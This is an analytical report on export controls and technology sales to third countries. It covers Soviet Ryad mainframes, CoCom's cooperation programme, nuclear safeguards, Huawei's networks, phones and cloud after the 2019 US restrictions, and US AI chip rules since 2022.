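Mainframe buyers relied on the seller for years of repairs. Spare parts were slow to arrive even inside the Soviet Union, and a buyer in Calcutta or Maputo was further from the factory. An IBM customer could usually call a local office, but the bloc's exporters had to build such services from almost nothing because they had little reason to provide them at home.

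Indian engineers did some of the work of adapting Ryad computers themselves. One official list of research projects, which Pedraja reposted to a mailing list for collectors of old computers, includes Indian-made extra memory for the ES-1030, the mid-sized Ryad model. Another project was to assemble a good medium-to-large system from a processor and attached devices of various makes. In 1982, a student at IIT Bombay designed a way to connect a floppy-disk drive to an ES-1030. Published work on the machine from this period cites a Russian handbook alongside American manuals for a disk drive and its controller chip. Using Soviet hardware this way took some skill, and a bank or railway that only wanted to run its payroll would have had little reason to try.

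Ryad computers could run many IBM programs, which made software less of a barrier. But the bloc was selling a slower version of IBM's product, so a customer who wanted IBM's software and could pay in dollars could buy from IBM instead.

Even the spacing of the metal pins on a chip could get in the way. Western manufacturers put the pins a tenth of an inch apart, which is 2.54 millimetres. Soviet manufacturers rounded the distance to 2.5. On a small chip with seven pins on each side there are six gaps, so the difference adds up to

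6 × 0.04 mm = 0.24 mm,

and a technician can usually push the chip into a Western socket. A chip with 40 pins has 19 gaps on each side, and the mismatch grows to 0.76 millimetres, which is enough to keep it from fitting properly. A repairer far from the Soviet Union therefore could not count on using a local Western spare, even one that was electrically identical. The problem had a fairly easy solution. Soviet factories made export versions of some chips with the Western spacing and marked them with an extra letter. The metric pins were a nuisance, and probably a small one next to slow repairs and weak performance.

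The performance gap was largest in some of the products the bloc most wanted to sell. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) put the American lead over the Soviet Union at three years or more in internal memory and more than ten in high-performance magnetic storage. Disk drives and other storage devices were Bulgaria's most profitable line. The Soviet armed forces bought them in large quantities at high prices, but customers who could choose American drives had much less reason to buy Bulgarian ones.

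### CoCom looks for partners

While the bloc struggled to sell computers to third countries, Western governments worried that those countries might sell it goods that CoCom restricted. Sweden and Switzerland, which had never joined CoCom, made some of these goods and cooperated informally and somewhat unpredictably. By the 1980s newly industrialising countries, several of them in Asia, could make restricted goods too. The National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), a study by an American expert panel, explains that CoCom could either lift controls on everything that outsiders also produced or bring the outsiders into the system.

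CoCom tried to bring in non-member countries through a programme called the Third Country Initiative, later Third Country Cooperation. Its members divided up the governments they would approach and asked each to adopt five measures. If a company in Singapore ordered an American computer, for example, Singapore's government would certify the import, confirm that the computer had arrived, and control any resale abroad. It would also help American officials check the buyer before they granted a licence and again after delivery, and it would cooperate in enforcement, including in its free-trade zones, where goods change hands on their way to other countries.

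The fifth measure went further by applying CoCom's list, which other governments had drawn up, to goods that the country made itself. If a factory in Singapore produced a computer that met CoCom's definition of a controlled item, Singapore was supposed to restrict its export, whether or not the factory used Western parts.

In return, the United States promised by law to give cooperating countries easier access to American goods. Washington granted the benefits one at a time as a government put the measures in place. One benefit was a decision on a licence application within 15 days, or 30 if officials asked for more time. Another let companies re-export less sensitive goods to China without asking the United States first. The National Academies counted nine benefits and thought only four had significant value. The table shows how many each country had received by December 1990.

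| Country | Benefits received, out of nine | When the United States granted them |
|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | 8 | June 1986 to July 1989 |
| Finland | 8 | August 1987 to July 1989 |
| Austria | 4 | December 1987 to March 1988 |
| Sweden | 3 | July 1987 |
| Singapore | 2 | October 1987 |
| South Korea | 0 (two due in late 1990) | – |

Switzerland and Finland had every benefit then available, because the ninth, a general licence for trade among CoCom members, was not yet final. South Korea signed an agreement in 1987, but its parliament did not ratify it until 1989.

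CoCom as a whole offered most countries no economic reward for cooperating and imposed no real penalty for refusing. Members other than the United States seldom restricted sales of controlled goods to countries outside the bloc, except for weapons and items that could aid their proliferation. A country that annoyed Washington could therefore often still buy from Europe or Japan. Some members were also reluctant to negotiate because they disliked asking other states to enforce what looked like foreign law. American officials mostly accepted this, since they doubted that their partners would insist on all five measures. According to the National Academies, the British view was that some initiative was better than none.

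The table does not include India, which Washington dealt with separately. The two governments reached an understanding in 1984 on protecting sensitive American technology. A few years later the United States allowed India to buy a Cray supercomputer for weather forecasting, but it was a less powerful model than India had wanted and came with limits on its use. India responded in 1988 by founding a state centre to build supercomputers. Its first machine, the PARAM 8000, appeared in 1991 and used British processors. Partial denial seems to have led India to build its own substitute, which still relied on a Western chip, and it did not push India into a Soviet technology sphere.

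The cooperation agreements widened CoCom's reach because neutral governments now helped check buyers for the West. But no agreement held Soviet and Western exporters to the same conditions when they sold a computer to India.

### Soviet reactors under common inspection

Such an agreement did exist for nuclear reactors, and Finland was subject to it while also cooperating with CoCom. Finland shared a long border with the Soviet Union, and Jensen-Eriksen writes that Finnish leaders after the Second World War thought their country could survive only if it stayed on cordial terms with Moscow. Finland bought two Soviet reactors for a power station at Loviisa, and they began supplying electricity in 1977 and 1980. The Finns insisted that the plant, nicknamed "Eastinghouse", have a Western-style containment building of a type designed by the American firm Westinghouse and control systems from the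 West German firm Siemens.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), to which both superpowers belonged, could inspect the fuel at Loviisa. Finland had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA inspection, known as safeguards, of all their nuclear material. The treaty also bars members from supplying such a state with nuclear fuel, or with equipment designed to process or use it, unless the material comes under safeguards. Soviet and American reactors therefore came with the same basic condition.

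The Soviet Union opposed safeguards in the IAEA's early years but changed its position in 1963. One reason was China, which had received Soviet help with its nuclear programme in the 1950s, then became a rival and tested a bomb in 1964. Another was the fear that West Germany might obtain nuclear weapons. The United States had similar worries about other countries. Each superpower already had thousands of warheads, so neither gave up much by agreeing to stop more countries from getting them.

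Inspectors mainly check a country's accounts against what is physically there. For a given period they calculate

material unaccounted for = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − measured closing stock.

If a plant starts with 100 fuel assemblies, receives 30 and sends away 20, it should have 110. If inspectors count 109, someone has to explain the missing one. Inspectors also use seals and cameras to detect movement between visits. These checks matter because one reactor of the Loviisa type produces about 100 kilograms of plutonium a year, mixed into its spent fuel, and the IAEA treats eight kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb.

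As a further safeguard, which also suited its business, the Soviet Union sold fresh nuclear fuel to Finland and its Eastern European allies and took back the spent fuel. This made it harder for customers to extract plutonium. They also relied on the Soviet Union for every refuelling, so a government that broke the rules risked losing its electricity. That dependence was uncomfortable, especially for allies with no other supplier, but it gave customers some reason to follow the rules between inspections.

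India refused to sign the treaty, and in 1974 it exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporters, including the United States and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London the next year. In 1978 they published common guidelines that required safeguards and called for restraint in selling the technology for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium. The Soviet Union required IAEA safeguards when it sold India heavy water, which some reactors need to sustain the nuclear reaction. India was a friendly country and a valuable customer, so this is fairly good evidence that Moscow took the common rules seriously. But the guidelines were not a treaty, and in 1988 the Soviet Union agreed to sell India two reactors with inspection of that plant alone. Some other exporters wanted inspectors to have access to all of a buyer's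 nuclear sites.

### Why computers had no equivalent

The difference may be due to the technology. Inspectors can count nuclear fuel assemblies, but a general-purpose computer can calculate wages in the morning and missile trajectories in the afternoon without leaving a physical trace. Software can be copied without reducing the original stock. Computing had no threshold comparable to eight kilograms of plutonium, and a finished computer did not depend on its supplier for anything like regular deliveries of reactor fuel.

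Yet Western sellers' visits to some of their customers in the East had shown that big machines could be inspected, though it was laborious. The bigger obstacle was probably that the two sides had no common aim. Both wanted to keep nuclear weapons from third countries, but neither had much reason to fear an ordinary mainframe in an Indian ministry. In computing, the West wanted to slow down the Soviet Union itself, and Moscow had no obvious reason to help.

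The comparison also makes the nuclear regime look better than it was in some ways. Its terms were unequal, since the superpowers kept their weapons and did not have to admit inspectors to their own plants, although both later opened some civilian sites voluntarily. Exporters had far fewer reactors than computers to track, and governments controlled nearly every sale. The Soviet Union's East European customers lacked the power to refuse its conditions. India, Pakistan and Israel did not join the treaty.

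Even while the superpowers shared these rules, CoCom kept a separate International Atomic Energy List of goods that its members would not freely sell to the Soviet bloc, according to the National Academies. American and Soviet officials could therefore agree on conditions for a reactor in Finland while the United States still withheld nuclear equipment from the Soviet Union.

The inspectors only checked that nobody diverted fuel, and they had no power to make a reactor safe. Early Soviet reactors in Bulgaria and East Germany lacked the kind of containment Finland had demanded. When a reactor at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine exploded in April 1986, no worldwide treaty required the Soviet Union to warn other countries promptly. Governments adopted such a treaty that September.

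## Huawei's networks, phones and cloud before and after the US restrictions of 2019

Huawei was founded in 1987 in Shenzhen, in southern China. It was only beginning to sell abroad when it sent its first team to Africa in 1998, four years after CoCom closed and 21 years before the United States put it on the Entity List. In a statement marking 20 years in Africa, Huawei (2018) said it had built 2G, then 3G and 4G networks there and had four training centres in the region. By then it operated in more than 170 countries and regions.

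The Soviet bloc had offered third countries a slower version of an American product. Huawei, by contrast, built its equipment to the same international mobile standards as its main European rivals, Ericsson of Sweden and Nokia of Finland, so an ordinary phone worked on any of their networks. A country could buy from Huawei without leaving anyone else's technical system, and price and credit strongly influenced its choice of supplier.

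### How a sale worked

Many sales began with diplomacy. Senior managers from Huawei, or from its smaller Chinese competitor ZTE, often travelled to Africa with Chinese government delegations, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Chinese Telecommunications Investment in Africa*. A Chinese state bank could then lend a foreign customer the money to buy from Huawei or ZTE, an arrangement called buyer's credit. This support let the two companies bid about 15 to 20 per cent below their competitors. Western suppliers also used export credit, though perhaps on a smaller scale.

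The loan could matter more than the discount. An operator that borrows the price of a network at interest rate *r* and repays it in equal instalments over *n* years pays

annual cost = price × *r* ÷ (1 − (1 + *r*)^−*n*).

Suppose that a rival charges $100 million and a commercial bank lends the operator that sum at 7 per cent over 15 years. The operator pays about $11.0 million a year. A 20 per cent discount would reduce that to $8.8 million, a 2 per cent loan without the discount to $7.8 million, and both together to $6.2 million. These interest rates are invented, but a finance ministry would compare real offers in the same way. 256 Business News' *Chinese telecom solutions suit African pockets* reports that Chinese state banks also approved loans faster than international institutions did and attached fewer conditions.

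Huawei then built the network or data centre and handed it over ready to use, an arrangement known as a turnkey project. It also trained and certified local engineers. Maintenance could be a separate contract, which not every customer signed.

Huawei also designed equipment for poor and remote places. In 2017 it launched RuralStar, a compact base station for areas with too few people to justify an ordinary tower. By the end of 2019, according to Huawei's *2019 Annual Report*, operators in more than 50 countries and regions were using it to reach over 40 million people.

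Huawei's foreign sales were growing quickly just before the restrictions. Converge Digest reports that in 2018 the company's revenue rose by 24.3 per cent in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, to 204.5 billion yuan, and by 21.3 per cent in the Americas.

### The 70 per cent claim

Writers on Huawei in Africa nearly always say that it built 70 per cent of the continent's 4G networks. A March 2019 *Foreign Policy* article by Amy Mackinnon credits the figure to Cobus van Staden of the South African Institute of International Affairs. 256 Business News's account of the article gives no count of networks, date or method for the figure.

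Writers soon stopped attributing the figure to its source. Rotberg's *Strengthening Network Reception in Africa* (2019) stated it as fact about two weeks later. Hruby's *The digital infrastructure imperative in African markets* (2021) added that Huawei had built half of the 3G networks. TechCabal's *Should Africa be worried about Chinese tech dominance* (2022) changed "built" to "own", although a company that installs a network for an operator does not control it as an owner would. Semafor's *China’s Digital Silk Road tightens grip on Africa* still gave about 70 per cent in 2026. African operators have added a great deal of 4G since 2019, so the share is unlikely to have stayed the same.

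It is also unclear whether the 70 per cent refers to networks, base stations or subscribers, and many operators buy from more than one supplier. ITWeb Africa's *Huawei claims leadership in LTE in Africa* reports a more precise claim. Huawei said it had built 189 of the world's 393 commercial 4G networks, or 48 per cent, including 35 in Africa and the Middle East, more than any other supplier had built there. Huawei was very probably the largest builder of African 4G, but nobody seems to have established its share. For the question of cause, the date of Van Staden's 70 per cent claim matters more than its accuracy, because it described Huawei as dominant two months before the Entity List decision.

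### What the restrictions cut off

The US restrictions on Huawei took effect on 16 May 2019. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) names Huawei and 68 affiliates outside the United States, in countries including Bolivia, Madagascar and Vietnam. It cites a 13-count American indictment that accuses Huawei of breaking sanctions on Iran and deceiving investigators. The licence requirement covered every item subject to US export rules, and officials would review applications with a presumption of denial.

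After the 2019 restrictions, Huawei could still get advanced chips designed by its subsidiary HiSilicon. Factories outside the United States made them, often with American tools but without enough American content to fall under the rules. In May 2020, Washington extended the foreign direct product rule to these chips. EMSNow's *BIS Amends Direct Product Rule To Target Huawei* (2020) explains that foreign manufacturers now needed a licence to supply Huawei with certain items that Huawei had produced or developed. Huawei could still buy chips designed by other firms until a second amendment in August covered those too. The Commerce Department said it was stopping Huawei's attempts to get round the controls.

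| Measure | Date | What Huawei lost |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | May 2019 | American parts, software and technology, including Google's phone services |
| Direct product rule, first extension | May 2020 | Chips of its own design from foreign factories that used specified American technology |
| Direct product rule, second extension | August 2020 | Other firms' chips made with such technology |
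| End of the temporary licence | August 2020 | Most remaining American support for equipment already in use |
| Campaign against Huawei in 5G | From 2019 | Customers, mostly in rich countries |

The temporary licence let American firms continue supporting existing Huawei networks and phones. When officials asked whether to keep it, 13 companies and trade associations said yes, while 12 individual or anonymous respondents were highly critical of it. The companies warned that ending it would harm rural American customers and create a security problem, because millions of Huawei phones worldwide would stop getting patches. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020) ended the licence but kept a narrower permission for cybersecurity work. It also listed 38 more affiliates, including Huawei's cloud businesses in Argentina, Brazil, Chile,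 Mexico, Peru, Singapore, South Africa and Thailand.

American officials campaigned against Huawei in 5G, under the name Clean Network, by urging other governments to keep Chinese equipment out of their networks. TechCabal reports that more than a dozen European countries had decided against Huawei by the end of 2020, but that African governments had not, because they needed the connections. Hruby also finds that the campaign succeeded only in Europe. Unlike the export controls, a ban on Huawei in Poland took away a customer without depriving the company of any technology. If sales later shifted towards poorer countries, these bans could explain the shift just as well as the loss of American chips could.

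Huawei's stockpiles delayed the effects of the US restrictions. The worst came in late 2020 and 2021, when the stockpiles began to run out, according to *MTN Consulting on Telco Network Infrastructure* (2022), a post on the IEEE ComSoc blog. Huawei's *2021 Annual Report* gives revenue of 636.8 billion yuan for 2021, down from about 860 billion in 2019.

### Network equipment since 2019

Huawei's network business did surprisingly well after the US restrictions of 2019. The market-research firm Dell'Oro, which tracks six kinds of telecoms equipment, from the radios on towers to the fibre-optic gear between cities, put Huawei's share of the world market at 28 per cent in 2019 and 31 per cent in 2020 (Wieland, *Huawei cements pole position in 2020 supplier rankings*, 2021). Its share was again 31 per cent in 2024, more than Nokia's and Ericsson's combined (TelecomTV, *Don’t expect a telco spending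 recovery in 2025*, 2025).

Huawei's share of the world telecom equipment market overstates its strength abroad, because Chinese operators buy mostly from Chinese suppliers and were spending heavily on 5G. Outside China, Huawei lost ground for a time, and in 2022 it had 18 per cent of the market, level with Ericsson and behind Nokia's 20 per cent. By 2024 it was the largest supplier even outside China, although TelecomTV's *Huawei is still the world’s biggest telecom equipment vendor* had predicted that it would probably lose more ground as Germany and others turned against it.

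IEEE ComSoc's *Telecom Equipment Market Extends Recovery as AI Infrastructure Spending Accelerates* (2026) reports that Huawei's share outside China rose again in the first half of 2026, while Ericsson and Nokia together lost about three percentage points. Part of the change came from the mix of products, since spending grew fastest on the fibre-optic and routing equipment that connects AI data centres. According to Microwave Journal's *RAN Down $9 Billion According to Dell'Oro Group*, Huawei was still only third outside China in 2024 in radio equipment, where governments have worried most about 5G.

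MTN Consulting's measure, which covers operators' spending on all kinds of network infrastructure, is less favourable to Huawei. It shows the company's share falling from a little over 20 per cent in 2020 to 18.9 per cent in 2021. In RCR Wireless News' *Telecom equipment market rebounds* (2025), Dell'Oro analyst Stefan Pongratz said Huawei's share had risen by roughly three points since the US effort to restrict it began, although the market open to it had undoubtedly shrunk.

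Huawei's network business held up much better than its phone business partly because it shipped far fewer units. Huawei had shipped about 150,000 5G base stations by mid-2019, according to IT Pulse, when it was selling some 200 million phones a year. A stockpile of scarce chips would therefore last much longer in networks than in phones. Losing Google apps such as Maps also didn't affect network equipment.

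Dell'Oro attributes Huawei's strength in the markets where it may still compete to its lead in all six categories, its higher research spending than competitors, and its focus on countries that remain open to it. Signal Integrity Journal's *Cloud Providers Boost Total Telecom in 2025* (2026) reports that Huawei's share, excluding North America but including China, reached a record 41 per cent in 2025. Huawei now has another reason to look abroad, unrelated to the US restrictions, because China's three big operators are moving money into computing and expect to cut spending on ordinary connections by 24 per cent in 2026.

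### Phones without Google

Huawei was the world's second-largest phone maker in 2019, with over 17 per cent of the market. By 2024 its share had fallen to about 4 per cent. Counterpoint Research's *Huawei says its AI phone has 'emotions' trained by DeepSeek* (2025) puts its 2024 shipments at 48.92 million, 95 per cent of them in China. TechInsights' *Huawei Delivered Record-High Smartphone Revenue and ASP in Q2 2024* gives an estimate of 89 per cent in China for the second quarter of 2024, so the exact share is uncertain.

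The US restrictions deprived Huawei's phones first of Google's services and then of advanced chips. Huawei could go on using the basic code of Android, Google's phone software, because it is open source. But Google supplies its own apps and app store under separate agreements, and the Entity List decision stopped it from supplying them on new Huawei phones. A buyer in Nairobi or Madrid would have had a phone without YouTube, Gmail, Google Maps or the usual way to install other apps. In China, the loss hardly mattered because Google's services were already largely unavailable, and NDTV reports that patriotic buying raised Huawei's sales there in 2019. The direct product rule then cut off Huawei's supply of advanced chips, which hurt it both in China and abroad.

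Huawei's revenue from Asia outside China fell by 13.9 per cent in 2019, the first year of the restrictions, according to KrASIA's *Huawei reports 19.1% revenue growth in 2019*. The article attributes the fall to the lack of Google services and the timing of operators' investment.

Huawei built a substitute operating system, HarmonyOS. By the end of 2025, more than 36 million devices were running its latest versions, and its app store offered over 350,000 apps and services, according to Zhang (2026) in *Huawei Sees Revenue Growth Slow in 2025 as Earnings Remain ‘Steady’*. Huawei's phones also recovered strongly in China, where the company led the market in the second quarter of 2026 with 23 per cent, its highest share since late 2020, according to Counterpoint Research's *China Smartphone Shipments Slip 2 Percent YoY in Q2 2026*. But Jiemian's *China smartphone shipments fall 0.6% in 2025;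 Huawei retakes top spot* shows that Huawei was not among the world's top five phone makers in 2025. China's market was large enough to sustain HarmonyOS, but foreigners saw little reason to adopt it.

Other Chinese companies took up much of the demand abroad. Xiaomi, vivo and OPPO ranked third to fifth worldwide in 2025. Transsion, also from Shenzhen, leads in Africa and had never sold a phone in China, according to MERICS's *African networks, smartphones*. It designs phones for African conditions, with long battery life for places where the power fails. One in three African smartphones was from its Tecno brand, according to a writer for the Center for Global Development. These companies kept Google's services, so the phones that spread through third countries were increasingly Chinese hardware running American software. Huawei, which faced the heaviest restrictions, sold very few of them.

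### Surveillance systems and government clouds

Huawei sells cities a package of cameras, command centres and software under the name "Safe City". The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, searched public sources in English and Chinese and found 73 agreements in 52 countries up to September 2019. Its report, *Watching Huawei's "Safe Cities"*, counts both contracts and memoranda of understanding, which do not commit anyone to buy. An agreement might cover anything from a whole country to a single private commercial development. *Huawei and African Safe Cities* (Shinn, 2019) lists 16 African countries with memoranda, including Ghana, Kenya, Ethiopia and Egypt.

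Counts like this probably miss many cases. Greitens (2020) compares studies that found Chinese surveillance technology in 18, 43 and 52 countries with Huawei's report for 2018, in which the company claimed over 700 cities in more than 100 countries. Huawei benefits from reporting a large number and seems to use the figure loosely. In its report for 2019, it again mentioned more than 700 cities, but as places that had chosen it for "digital transformation", a much vaguer category. Either way, most of the known safe-city business dates from before the restrictions or from their first few months.

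CSIS found that 71 per cent of the agreements were in countries that the American organisation Freedom House rated partly free or not free, compared with a little over half of all countries at the time. This fits the fear that China exports authoritarian methods, though the tilt is milder than the 71 per cent figure alone suggests. Countries' income predicted adoption about as well as their freedom did, with 71 per cent of agreements in middle-income countries.

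The systems may do little to help the police. Huawei claimed that crime fell by 46 per cent in 2015 in the parts of Kenya its equipment covered. CSIS checked this against police figures, which show a smaller fall in Nairobi and a slight rise in Mombasa. By 2017 reported crime in Nairobi was higher than before the installation.

A second CSIS dataset, in *Huawei's Global Cloud Strategy*, covers deals for data centres and online government services such as tax, identity cards and elections. It lists 70 deals between Huawei and foreign governments or state-owned companies in 41 countries up to April 2021. Africa had 36 per cent of the deals. In 60 per cent, Huawei supplied both the hardware and the services. Where the researchers could identify the financing, it nearly always came from China, mostly from two state policy banks. Serbia got one data centre with Huawei equipment through a $2 million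 Chinese grant.

Nearly half of the deals with known dates came after the start of 2018, although the list goes back to 2006, as the American broadcaster VOA notes. The restrictions may have contributed to this apparent increase, but the dates alone are not enough to establish that. CSIS thinks cloud computing became essential to Huawei's survival once it lost access to phone chips. However, the count includes 2018 and early 2019, before the Entity List decision. Demand for cloud services was also rising everywhere, and the pandemic raised it further. In addition, recent announcements are easier to find online than old ones.

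Neither dataset includes governments that turned Huawei down or deals that its rivals won, so researchers can't tell from these data alone whether poor countries preferred Huawei or just bought more equipment from every supplier.

Huawei's cloud business also remained small. CSIS put its share of the world market for rented computing infrastructure at 4 per cent. In 2025 Huawei's cloud revenue fell by 3.5 per cent to 32.2 billion yuan, less than 4 per cent of the company's total, but its Ascend AI chips have since given Huawei Cloud a new selling point.

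### What it costs to leave

A mobile operator that wants to drop Huawei has to replace equipment on every tower, and customers may lose service during the work. The trade body GSMA estimated in 2019 that a ban on Chinese equipment would add about €55 billion to the cost of 5G in Europe and delay it by about 18 months. GSMA represents operators, who wanted to keep a cheap supplier, so the estimate may be high. Poorer countries would find even a much smaller bill harder to pay. In 2020 Ghana agreed to finance more than 2,000 RuralStar sites for over 3.4 million people, according to Tech Labari's *How Huawei Slowly Built A Strong Foundation in Africa’s Technology Ecosystem*. That is roughly 1,700 people per site, too few for most companies to pay to rebuild a rural tower.

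An operator's old network also influences its choice of the next one. Early 5G systems relied on the operator's existing 4G core, the central computers that route calls and data, so it was usually simplest to stay with the same supplier. Newer "standalone" 5G has its own core, so moving to it is a natural time for an operator to change supplier or commit to the same one for another decade.

Papua New Guinea shows how it can become harder for a government to replace a supplier's systems over time, and also how this can fail to happen. In 2012 it hired Huawei to put citizens' personal details into a central database and issue identity cards. In 2018 Huawei completed a $53 million national data centre there. In theory, the country now depended on Huawei, because to leave it would have to buy a new data centre, move the population's records to another system without losing or corrupting them,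 and find technicians who understood the replacement.

Papua New Guinea had made little use of either project. By 2018 the identity scheme had registered only a small fraction of citizens. In a 2020 report, the planning ministry complained of constant technical trouble, and the government had never signed a maintenance agreement because it thought the price too high. Planners had not budgeted properly for running the data centre, which fell into disrepair. With few records to move and few services to interrupt, the country could probably have given up the equipment at less expense than one where it worked well, but it could not recover the money it had spent. State data centres in Ghana and Tanzania also failed to attract enough users. CSIS found financial, operational or security trouble in 16 per cent of the 70 deals it examined.

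The cost of the skills shortage is harder to estimate. Algeria and Egypt pressed Huawei to manufacture locally and share technology. El Kadi (2022), in *How Huawei's Localization in North Africa Delivered Mixed Returns*, finds that the company responded in ways that improved its image but did little to build local skills. Engineers with a Huawei certificate can keep a network running, but the certificate doesn't prepare them to design a replacement.

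### Price, credit or denial

One explanation for Huawei's strength in poorer countries is that it turned to them after Washington closed the rich markets. Another is that low prices and state credit had already helped it sell there long before. Huawei's revenue by region helps somewhat in choosing between them. The 2018 figure for Asia-Pacific is calculated from the percentage fall that KrASIA reports for 2019, and the 2025 figure for the Americas from the 4.2 per cent share of revenue in IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei FY2025* (2026).

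| Region | 2018, billion yuan | 2025, billion yuan | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 372 | 616 | +66% |
| Europe, Middle East and Africa | 205 | 161 | −21% |
| Asia-Pacific outside China | 82 | 50 | −39% |
| Americas | 48 | 37 | −23% |

Seven years later, Huawei was selling less in every foreign region, even before adjusting for inflation. China now provides about 70 per cent of the company's revenue, up from roughly half in 2018. The regional figures include phones, whose collapse in sales abroad accounts for much of the decline, and they combine Africa with Europe, so network sales in Africa could have grown. But the figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that the restrictions set off a general expansion into the rest of the world.

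There is strong evidence that Huawei's networks and surveillance systems spread for reasons that predate the US restrictions. Before May 2019, Huawei had already spent two decades in Africa, its foreign revenue was growing fast, and its position in African 4G was well known. None of the African customers discussed here turned to Huawei because they had lost access to Western equipment. They mostly lacked an offer they could afford, and some still do. Semafor reports that Kenya's president has confirmed that a $1 billion data centre backed by Microsoft and the Emirati firm G42 will not go ahead.

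The restrictions seem to have changed where Huawei put its effort. Dell'Oro's remark about concentrating on open markets supports this, and so, more weakly, does the run of cloud deals. Huawei was excluded from European 5G and lost its chip supply at almost the same time, so no one can separate the effects neatly. The exclusion is the likelier reason for more attention to Africa, the Gulf or South-East Asia, because it left Huawei needing new customers, whereas a chip shortage alone would have left it with less to sell anywhere. The denial of technology hit phones hardest and almost completely stopped their spread abroad.

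### Security complaints and the rules that came with the equipment

The main American charge is that Beijing could use Huawei to spy, which Huawei denies (IEEE ComSoc, *China (led by Huawei) in bid to take over Africa’s telecom networks*, 2021). The known incidents provide mixed evidence. A leaked assessment found systematically poor security in the Papua New Guinea data centre, which would have exposed it to any competent hacker. Old, well-known ransomware took Cabo Verde's online government services down for four days. Chinese hackers reportedly copied server data and video footage from the African Union's headquarters. This last incident is closest to the American charge, but it does not establish that Huawei helped the hackers.

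Some critics worry more about leverage than about spying. Andrew Davenport of the consultancy RWR Advisory Group told *Foreign Policy* that a leader whose popularity depends partly on cheap connections may hesitate to offend the country that supplies them. African phone users have already experienced a similar dependence on the United States. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) points out that people across the continent with newer Huawei phones had poor access to key apps because of a decision in Washington.

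Responsibility for surveillance is also in dispute. In Myanmar's capital, Naypyidaw, the authorities installed 335 Huawei cameras as part of a system that recognises faces and number plates. Huawei says it did not supply the recognition software. Privacy International's *Mapping Huawei’s Smart Cities creep* argues that the software would be useless without the cameras, and adds that Myanmar had no law on data protection or surveillance. Bulelani Jili, a Harvard researcher, puts more of the blame on the governments that use such equipment to undermine democratic values.

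Countries that bought Huawei's systems did not automatically adopt Chinese rules. Freedom House reported that Chinese officials increased their activity in Africa, including training courses, before Tanzania and Uganda passed restrictive laws on cybercrime and the media. Both governments had their own reasons to want such laws, so the timing at most suggests Chinese influence. American export rules applied to Huawei's local cloud businesses in Brazil and South Africa, but they govern the supply of equipment and do not cover how customers there protect the data stored on it.

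Malaysia has gone further than most countries in bringing Huawei into its security work. In July 2026 its national cybersecurity agency signed a memorandum with the company on joint research, training and tools for encryption, according to ChinaTechNews' *Huawei Inks Deal for Crypto Tools and Infrastructure Build-out with Malaysian Government* (2026). The memorandum places no duties on American companies that sell to Malaysia. The mobile operator U Mobile had already split construction of its 5G network between Huawei and ZTE.

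## US and Chinese rules and offers to third countries since 2022

In October 2022 the United States, which could already cut off individual companies through the Entity List, restricted access for China as a whole to advanced AI chips, the computers that contain them and the equipment for making them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the rule a year later. Because AI chips are easy to resell, and customers can use them from another continent, American officials trying to keep them from Chinese companies have repeatedly regulated buyers in other countries too.

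### From China to its trading partners

To define an advanced chip without naming products, officials used a measure now called total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × length of the operation in bits.

Nvidia's A100, a leading AI chip of the time, performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992. That exceeded the limit of 4,800, but at first the limit applied only to chips that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia slowed the A100's connections to 400 gigabytes per second and sold it in China as the A800. The 2023 rule dropped the connection-speed test, so selling the A800 there required a licence too.

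The 2023 rule required licences for advanced chips going to several dozen more countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, because officials feared that dealers there would pass the chips on to China. It also required licences for chips going to any company whose ultimate parent was in China, even if the company itself was in a country such as Malaysia.

*All In*, by the consultancy Rhodium Group, described the 2023 package as a bet that foreign governments and companies would resist at first and then comply. American policymakers were also betting that American technology would advance faster than China and others could replace it.

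According to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule*, Chinese companies could still get computing power by buying chips through other firms or renting overseas data centres that had obtained them legitimately. A company in Beijing could therefore use a chip in Johor that it could not have imported. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that renting was generally allowed because the bureau had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that supplying computing power over a network fell outside its export rules.

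### Three tiers that nobody enforced

In the Biden administration's last days, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) sorted the world's countries into three tiers for export controls. The United States and 18 allies, including Britain, Japan and Norway, faced few limits. Exports to China, Russia and other states under an American arms embargo were likely to be refused. Most other countries were in the middle tier, including Singapore, Malaysia, Brazil, Switzerland and Poland.

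A middle-tier country could generally import chips worth 790 million TPP from 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100s. Small orders did not count towards the quota. Large cloud companies from the top tier could apply for a general authorisation, which let them place up to 7 per cent of their AI computing power in any one middle-tier country if they met security requirements. The framework also controlled the most powerful AI models, except open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public.

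Companies did not have to comply with the AI diffusion framework until 15 May 2025, 120 days after its publication, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). On 13 May, after protests from American companies and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the framework. Because the quotas never applied, they cannot have left any country short of chips. At most, they made governments in the middle tier nervous about relying on the United States.

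### The guidance on Ascend chips

On the day it abandoned the framework, the bureau issued guidance about Huawei's Ascend AI chips. In its announcement, the bureau said that using them anywhere in the world violated US export controls. Officials soon softened this to a warning about the risks but kept the legal argument.

The guidance was based on the foreign direct product rule. An advanced Chinese chip has probably depended at some stage on American design software or factory tools, so its maker probably needed an American licence. The bureau presumed that Huawei did not have one. American law also forbids anyone to buy, use, finance, transport or service an item if they know that an earlier transaction involving it broke the rules. So a Malaysian company that installed Huawei's Ascend chips could be breaking American law even if it had never bought anything from the United States. The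 guidance named the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, and made an allowance for firms that obtained a chip only to analyse it.

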